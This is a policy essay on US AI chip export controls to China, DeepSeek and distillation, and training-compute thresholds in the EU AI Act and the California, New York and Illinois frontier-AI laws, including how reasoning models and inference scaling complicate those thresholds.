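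Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and became one of a small group of officials who worked on chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he had arrived with hypotheses about compute that he "couldn't prove to anyone". The scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced him, but only a few years of results supported them. The controls took effect in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

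Officials publicly justified the controls by pointing to other uses of the chips, such as modelling nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Those reasons would have held even if the scaling laws had failed the following year. Officials therefore did not have to persuade their colleagues that AI would become very powerful, and supporting the policy required less confidence in the forecast than Buchanan had.

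Buchanan regards the hypotheses as vindicated, and they largely are, in the sense that developers have kept getting better models by using more compute. Whether withholding chips would hold China back is a separate question, and he has a stake in the answer because he helped design the policy. He claims less for the policy than some of its supporters do. He thinks a lead in compute only gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time.

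### What the chip rules measured

A chip control has to define which chips are too capable to sell, and three properties matter most. The first is how fast the chip does arithmetic. Regulators measure this as *total processing performance* (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second is *link bandwidth*, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. The third is *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which it reads from its own memory. The table gives approximate figures for Nvidia's main AI chips, with bandwidth in gigabytes per second.

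| Chip | TPP | Link bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, made for China | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, made for China | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and link bandwidth of at least 600. Links matter most in large training runs. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, and an A100 holds at most 80, so engineers have to divide the model among many chips. The chips exchange results throughout every step of training, and wait if the links are slow. A small model running on one chip hardly needs links. The rule was therefore aimed fairly precisely at frontier training, but a chip with slower links could legally do any amount of arithmetic. Nvidia announced the A800 within about a month, and the H800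 followed. The A800 did as much arithmetic as the A100 but had link bandwidth of 400.

In October 2023, the second rule dropped the link test. It controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could divide a large chip into pieces that each fell below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 6. If the maker divides it into three, each piece has a TPP of only 1,600 but the same density, so the rule still covers it. Buchanan now says he would have used performance density in 2022.

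The rule also covered a lower band of chips, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under both limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. It can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it has more memory bandwidth, which the rule did not limit.

### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

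A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 40 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H20 needs 10 milliseconds to read them, which allows 100 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic takes only about 0.3 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time reading from memory. An H100 could do the arithmetic more than six times as fast, but it would write only about 84 tokens a second because its memory is slower.

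In training, the whole text is already available, so the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the model's parameters, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A company serving many users can get a similar effect by generating the next token for all of them at once, which restores some of the H100's advantage. But the chip must also store and read separate data for each conversation, and this data grows as the conversation gets longer.

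This was a modest concern when most answers were a few hundred tokens long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and such models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. If the notes take 100 kilobytes per token, 50,000 tokens fill 5 gigabytes for one user, and 20 users need more than an H100's entire memory. Developers also train reasoning models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, so a chip that is good at generating text is now useful for training models as well as running them. As a result, the same H20 chip had become a more dangerous export from the American government's point of view.

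### Restrictions and reversals, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, the government also restricted sales to China of *high-bandwidth memory*, the stacked memory used in AI chips. Buchanan regrets that this came so late. In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The administration let sales resume three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

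In January 2026 it went further and agreed to consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500. The H200 is well within those limits, although its TPP is more than three times the limit set in 2023. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, with a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on the way.

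China's government then limited the imports. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

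Nvidia had argued that a ban on sales would give the Chinese market to Chinese chip makers. The Chinese government seems to agree, and it wants that result. It faces the choice in Arthur's second table, where one technology starts out worse but improves faster with use. If Chinese companies buy H200s now, their models will improve sooner, but domestic chip makers will lose the customers and experience they need to catch up. A government that expected compute to matter for only a year or two would have little reason to accept slower progress on models now.

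Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

### Renting instead of buying

All these rules concerned where a chip was, so a Chinese company could still train a model on chips in Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House of Representatives but had not become law.

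The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a remote-access rule in November 2026, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that would have set up worldwide licensing, including its export category for AI model parameters. The government had already used export controls in another way in June 2026, against an American company's models.

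Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s, too few for a frontier training run today but enough to run a model for many users. The measure again counts arithmetic and ignores memory bandwidth, the gap Nvidia used when it designed the H20. Laws that apply above a compute threshold have a related problem because they count the compute used in training.

### What DeepSeek-R1 revealed about the controls

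DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after o1, and R1 performed about as well. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed, or that compute mattered less than they had thought.

Most of the compute went into DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of that run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that such savings fit an existing trend, in which the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months.

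A rough check supports this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. V3 appeared 21 months later. If the required compute halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 6.2 in that time, to 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek used. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but by much less than the headlines suggested.

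DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, so that data could move while the other units kept calculating. The limit on links was therefore a real handicap, but one that skilled programmers could work around. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule measured the wrong thing, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if DeepSeek had been unable to buy the H800. Egan quotes the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never held it back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

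### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have benefited from American chips without access to them, through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A reasoning model's written solutions are especially useful because they show each step as well as the answer. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its own R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, that model solved 47.0%.

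Egan notes a widespread belief that R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. American developers do also use it, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason China has been closing the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies considered it one cause among several.

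Chip controls can't stop distillation, because it moves text across the border. Developers can limit it by detecting suspicious accounts and by hiding a model's reasoning, but both measures also inconvenience honest customers. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it helps a follower more than a leader, which matters for policy.

### How to read a gap of a few months

The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. A large disadvantage in compute produces a surprisingly short delay, so a lag of this size doesn't show that four years of controls had little effect.

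Suppose the leading developers' training compute keeps growing 4.5 times a year, in line with Kolt and colleagues' estimate, and better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of about 12.7 a year. A laboratory with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the compute would be 11 months behind, and one with a quarter of the compute would be six to seven months behind. The observed gap is therefore about what one would expect if the controls had left Chinese developers with a quarter of the compute. One would also expect about the same gap if they had plenty of chips and slightly worse algorithms, or very few chips and a good supply of distilled text.

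Egan predicted in July 2025 that the gap should widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly hindered China. The gap has not clearly widened, but it is also unclear whether the controls increasingly hindered China, since the US government relaxed them and Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres. This is weak evidence because the article does not describe those signs. If it is correct, Chinese companies were going to considerable trouble to get the best chips, which suggests that compute was still a key driver even though the controls did not fully block access to it.

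### Memory becomes scarce for everyone

In 2026 AI also began to be limited by a shortage that no government had planned, that of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 chip carries 141 gigabytes of it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. They stack ordinary memory chips and connect them vertically, and each gigabyte uses about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of laptop memory.

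The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now tie up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). New factories take years to build. Reasoning models add to demand because their long answers need a lot of memory.

The shortage affects American companies too, so it doesn't widen their lead as an export control might. But it may well hurt Chinese chip makers more, because the restrictions of December 2024 cut them off from the main suppliers of the best memory. A Chinese factory that can produce fast enough processors still needs that memory to make a good AI chip. Counting China's processors or adding up their TPP would therefore overstate how much compute the country can add.

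### What survived of Lee's thesis

Lee's forecast that China would catch up in five years failed, because no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 in September 2023. His ten-year forecast runs until 2028. The mechanism he proposed was also wrong for the AI systems that now matter most. Records of bicycle rides and food deliveries contributed almost nothing to language models, and a country's population is a weak predictor of how much useful text its developers can use. Only about 5% of the web pages in Common Crawl, the public archive from which many developers take their text, are in Chinese.

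He was right about implementation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched o1 within about four months, which few people would have expected if progress depended mainly on a thousand top researchers, most of them in the United States. Its success fits his picture of China as having many capable engineers who can quickly build on a discovery made elsewhere. His account of data also still applies to products such as video feeds and lending, where companies learn from their own customers' behaviour.

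Data in general turned out to be scarcer than the 2020 scaling laws implied. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, while the 2020 laws had recommended 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

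Developers have quickly increased the amount of text they train on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text, which works nearly as well as finding new text for up to about four repetitions. They also generate synthetic text and train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both of these methods use compute to produce training data, so a developer with plenty of chips can make up for some of the shortage.

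The data developers most want now is expert work with reliable answers, and they pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write it. Users may also become a source. When a programmer accepts or corrects a model's code, the company learns something about which solutions work, and a better product would bring it more such corrections. This is the loop Lee described, but it favours the company with the most skilled users, who need not live in the company's own country.

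## Laws based on training compute and the turn to reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, most lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI models, and not only the chips behind them, used a *compute threshold* to decide which models to cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers chose it when training compute was the best available guide to a model's capabilities. Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capabilities before most of the duties took effect.

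### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law would ideally cover models according to what they can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that compute is an objective measure, that nobody can train an advanced model without it, and that it corresponds to performance, apart from occasional surprising leaps. A compute threshold also exempts small companies and universities, which cannot afford the largest runs.

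A high threshold affects few developers because training runs that reach it are expensive. An H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first training-compute threshold, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers above it had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters, and their safety test results to the government. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious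 incidents and guard against theft. The best models of the day, such as GPT-4, were above the European threshold, but no model then known had reached the American one.

President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European figure was still in force in September 2026 and notes that neither threshold counted inference.

Pistillo and colleagues thought a threshold should only be a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and that it needed a mechanism for updates. The AI Act lets the Commission update the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk if its capabilities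 or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a model above the figure can argue that it does not pose such risk. The American order had told the Commerce Department to replace 10<sup>26</sup> with technical conditions and keep them up to date, but a new president revoked the order.

### How o1 gained from longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it can do little work on a hard problem if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more computation and results to build on. Earlier models could do this when a user asked, but they often made an early mistake and continued without correcting it. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning that led to good answers, and the model learned to check its steps and abandon approaches that were not working.

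OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier general model, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI also published two charts, one showing that accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the compute used for answering. Both charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again.

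The second chart poses a problem for a threshold based on training compute, because two people can get quite different capabilities from the same model if one of them uses more compute on each answer.

Extra attempts help most when somebody can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 89% of the time. A computer can pick out a correct formal proof, or a correct program if there are good tests for it, but it cannot reliably pick out a good business plan.

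### Ord's two scenarios

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the consequences for policy in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which the research organisation Forethought published in February 2025. He was writing after reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. In his view, the effects would depend on whether developers used the extra inference compute each time somebody asked a question, or used it in training, by having one model reason at length and training the next model on the results.

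If developers increase the inference compute a model uses once deployed a hundredfold, instead of training larger models, the chips that trained a new model can run only 1% as many copies of it when it is ready. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread. Anyone who stole a model's parameters, or downloaded an open-weight model, would still have to pay for the inference, so Ord expected both theft and open-weight models to matter less. Companies could also spread inference over many smaller data centres, making it harder for governments to find frontier developers by looking for enormous buildings. A model below a training-compute threshold might also perform as well as one above it.

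An appendix to the essay compares the costs. Leaving out constant factors and the later stages of training, it gives

total compute ≈ *N* × *D* + *d* × *N* × *I*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions people ask and *I* the number of tokens per answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord uses 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training and use then cost the same once people have asked ten billion questions. A company at that point would multiply its total compute by 5.5 if it made every answer ten times as long.

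By the same formula, one ordinary answer takes a ten-billionth of the compute used in training, and an answer with 10,000 times as much reasoning still takes only a millionth. High inference costs can therefore deter a business with millions of customers without deterring a person who wants help with one weapon.

If developers use the inference compute during training, most of these effects disappear. Reasoning models could produce the high-quality text that developers were running short of, and pre-training could start growing again. Thresholds would still work in principle, because inference done during training counts as training compute. The finished model might need little extra reasoning, which would make its parameters worth stealing. Ord worried more about secrecy, because the AI Act's threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the European market, so a company could improve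 its models internally for a long time without telling anyone. He recommended requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

### Amplification and distillation

The fastest version of the training scenario is a loop that DeepMind had already used for the game of Go. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained neural network.

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. At first these numbers are useless.
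2. The program *amplifies* the network by searching ahead, and consults it many times before choosing a move. The search corrects some of the network's mistakes, so the two together play better than the network alone.
3. The amplified player plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. The program *distils* the results back into the network. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the choices made after searching, and its estimates closer to who actually won.
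5. The improved network guides the next round of search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of self-play and training.

Go players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Without search, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore raised a random network to professional level, but search still added 2,130 points. If language models behave similarly, their developers will still have to spend compute on some reasoning during use, even if the loop works.

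A developer could amplify a language model by letting it reason at length, then distill it by training a new model to give the same final answers without the long reasoning. The developer could then let the new model reason at length too. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model in a single round, and the smaller model learned to write out long reasoning instead of answering without it.

Ord cautioned that the loop might not work for language. It might stop improving early, or each round might need a larger model. Go also has the great advantage that its rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming offer something similar, but most other work does not. When he revised the essay as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that October, he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models, which he considered a reason to doubt its usefulness.

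Later evidence is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that developers are making models smaller than the 2022 scaling laws recommend for their training compute, and that the ratio of actual to recommended size halves about every 15 months. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, although other averaging methods give factors from 27 to 32,000. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. But companies would want small, cheap models just to serve customers, so the trends do not show that anyone is running the loop.

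### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing models that reason for different lengths of time:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform like one trained with 10<sup>26.8</sup> FLOP, or roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, which is well above both thresholds. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, so four such increases are worth 2.8. The 0.7 comes from earlier research in which a tenfold increase was often worth between 0.5 and 1. Using those two values instead gives 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

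Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced training. On one of the benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and those trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. Each order of magnitude of inference therefore replaces about 0.71 (1/1.4) orders of magnitude of training, which is almost exactly Ord's rate.

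The post's own token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Neither figure is precise, because the analysis groups models into bands half an order of magnitude wide. Two models from bands nominally one order apart may differ by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 orders. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a smaller model usually does less arithmetic per token.

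The table shows how a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would perform at each rate, expressed as the training compute of an equivalent model.

| Increase in inference | Ord's rule (0.7) | At 1.4 orders per order saved | At 1.16 orders per order saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10<sup>24.7</sup> | 10<sup>24.7</sup> | 10<sup>24.9</sup> |
| 100 times | 10<sup>25.4</sup> | 10<sup>25.4</sup> | 10<sup>25.7</sup> |
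| 1,000 times | 10<sup>26.1</sup> | 10<sup>26.1</sup> | 10<sup>26.6</sup> |
| 10,000 times | 10<sup>26.8</sup> | 10<sup>26.9</sup> | 10<sup>27.4</sup> |

Whether the thresholds hold depends much more on how much inference a real model can use before more reasoning stops helping than on the choice of rate. Under Ord's rule, the model reaches the European threshold with 27 times as much inference and the American one with about 720 times as much. If it stops improving at 100 times, it passes the European threshold but not the American one.

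Ord acknowledged these plateaus from the start but expected researchers to push them back quickly. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. But o3 was also a better-trained model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra compute. When OpenAI ran o3 itself with 172 times as much compute, its score rose from 76% to 88%. That gain is useful, but it is little evidence of what a much weaker model could do with 10,000 times as much.

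Ruiloba Portilla finds that performance levels off as models use more tokens in every half-year of releases, though newer models can generally use more tokens before this happens. Models with more training compute also do better at every level of inference compute, but the size of the benefit varies by task. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests. This is mildly reassuring for training-compute thresholds, since regulators worry most about the hardest tasks.

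However, the data may make the plateaus look firmer than they are. A score cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off as models get close to that. The analysis also covers only single runs, leaving out methods that make many attempts and combine or filter them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which let an Alibaba model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Somebody who badly wants one good answer would use this kind of method. The evidence weakens Ord's most extreme example, but a gain of one or two orders of magnitude is quite plausible, and one order of magnitude is enough to matter for the European threshold.

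### How Ord's predictions have fared

Ord softened his claims slightly between the February and October 2025 versions of his paper. He first wrote that inference during deployment would be "breaking" governance by thresholds, and later that it would "complicate" it. He now expected open-weight models and stolen parameters to become only "somewhat" less important. He also added an exception for people who need high performance on just a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to make a biological weapon, because more inference makes more models good enough for them.

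The prediction about open-weight models looks weakest. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that extra inference narrows the gap between the best closed models and the open-weight ones behind them. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Under Ord's rule, 2.5 times as much inference is worth less than a doubling of training compute, so the gap on those tests must already have been small. Ord may still be right that expensive reasoning makes open-weight models less attractive to businesses. But most concern about these models is about misuse, which may require only a few answers.

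Ord's starting assumption is also out of date. He considered a future in which training compute stayed near GPT-4's level. By 2026 a handful of models had exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4's total, and analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Some of that growth came from reinforcement learning, during which a model generates a great deal of text. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Ord put the amount at roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and thought it had produced surprisingly little improvement. Developers have therefore increased inference both in use and in training, and Ord had expected them to do some of each.

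Giant data centres are still necessary. OpenAI and its partners planned a single site in Abilene, Texas, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Companies can use such sites for inference as well as training, so the Abilene plan does not refute Ord's claim that inference could be spread out. But because the largest developers still use such sites, officials can find them by looking for large buildings.

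His point about cost probably holds only for short periods. If the price of a given level of performance falls 73-fold a year, that decline cancels out a hundredfold increase in inference in about 13 months. A system that is too expensive to replace anyone could therefore be cheap a year later.

Ord was right that models below a threshold would match models that regulators worried about, although inference was only part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1, took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold. Better algorithms also contributed by reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. At Egan's rate of a halving every eight months, that compute fell by a factor of about 13 between June 2024 and December 2026. A developer could then use 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to match the performance that took 10<sup>25</sup> when the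 EU adopted its law. Under Ord's rule, giving a model about 40 times as much inference would have the same effect. Nobody has yet found a plateau in algorithmic progress, so over several years it may well weaken a fixed threshold more than reasoning does.

### Three gaps and three reforms

Caparelli Piochi turned these concerns into proposals for regulators in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The paper identifies three problems and proposes a reform for each.

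| Gap | What goes wrong | Proposed reform |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | A developer combines a model below the threshold with long reasoning and reaches frontier performance | Developers declare the maximum reasoning budget that users can set for each call to the model |
| Evaluation staleness | Testers use a fixed amount of inference, and users later apply more | Developers test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including the maximum |
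| Reasoning opacity | Auditors cannot see a model's reasoning, or the visible reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer | Companies keep full records of the reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request |

None of these reforms requires a scientific breakthrough, and the second is the most clearly useful. Smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times their size, so a test at one fixed level of inference compute may be a very poor guide to how a model will perform for users. The EU has already partly adopted this idea. Its code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account.

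The first reform is weaker. Caparelli Piochi proposes adding all three to technical annexes to that code, but the code's safety rules apply only to models already classified as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would not have to declare a budget unless the Commission designated the model individually. A limit on each call also does not limit total use, because a user can make many calls.

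*The Inference Gap* argues that agents make all three problems worse, because one task may involve hundreds of calls. It is right about testing, since a long series of calls may produce behaviour that nobody would see in a single call. The paper also warns that total inference can far exceed the compute used in training, which is true across all users but not for a typical task. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so 500 calls of 50,000 tokens each take about 1.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or about half a millionth of its training compute. A regulator who searched for dangerous tasks by looking for unusually high compute use would miss nearly all of them.

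The proposal does not cover distillation, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, and open-weight models would need a different rule because their developers do not control how people run them. Recording a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

Ord considered changing the threshold to cover every model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus those above 10<sup>24</sup> trained to benefit from long reasoning. He thought this would complicate the rules and blur a clear line. It would also cover very many models today, because almost every serious developer now trains for reasoning. Goemans and colleagues prefer to supplement rules about models with rules about the companies that develop them, the systems built on them and the cloud services that run them. They point out that good software around a model can matter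 as much as long reasoning. For example, Google's Big Sleep became the first AI agent to find a previously unknown security flaw after its developers gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger.

### The triggers in three state laws

American states kept the compute threshold after the federal government dropped it. California's first attempt, in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of compute. It would also have covered some fine-tuned versions of those models, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure but imposes much lighter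 duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
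| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| First official recommendations for updates | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All three laws count the compute used in later training as well as in the original run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as part of California's count. This was sensible, because a law that counted only pre-training would have left out perhaps half the compute used to train Grok 4.

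A developer's obligations depend on the revenue test. In California, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a brief report on each model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states.

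Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's law defined large developers by their spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. That version also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. The 2026 amendment removed both provisions. New York thus dropped the only trigger in the three laws that dealt with distillation, in the same year that American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial scale.

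The laws would remain effective if AI progress came to depend more on reinforcement learning, because the compute used for it counts towards the threshold. If progress came to depend more on reasoning at the time of use, some capable small models would fall below the threshold. The laws would still cover the leading companies as long as their best models also took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which seems likely for the next few years.

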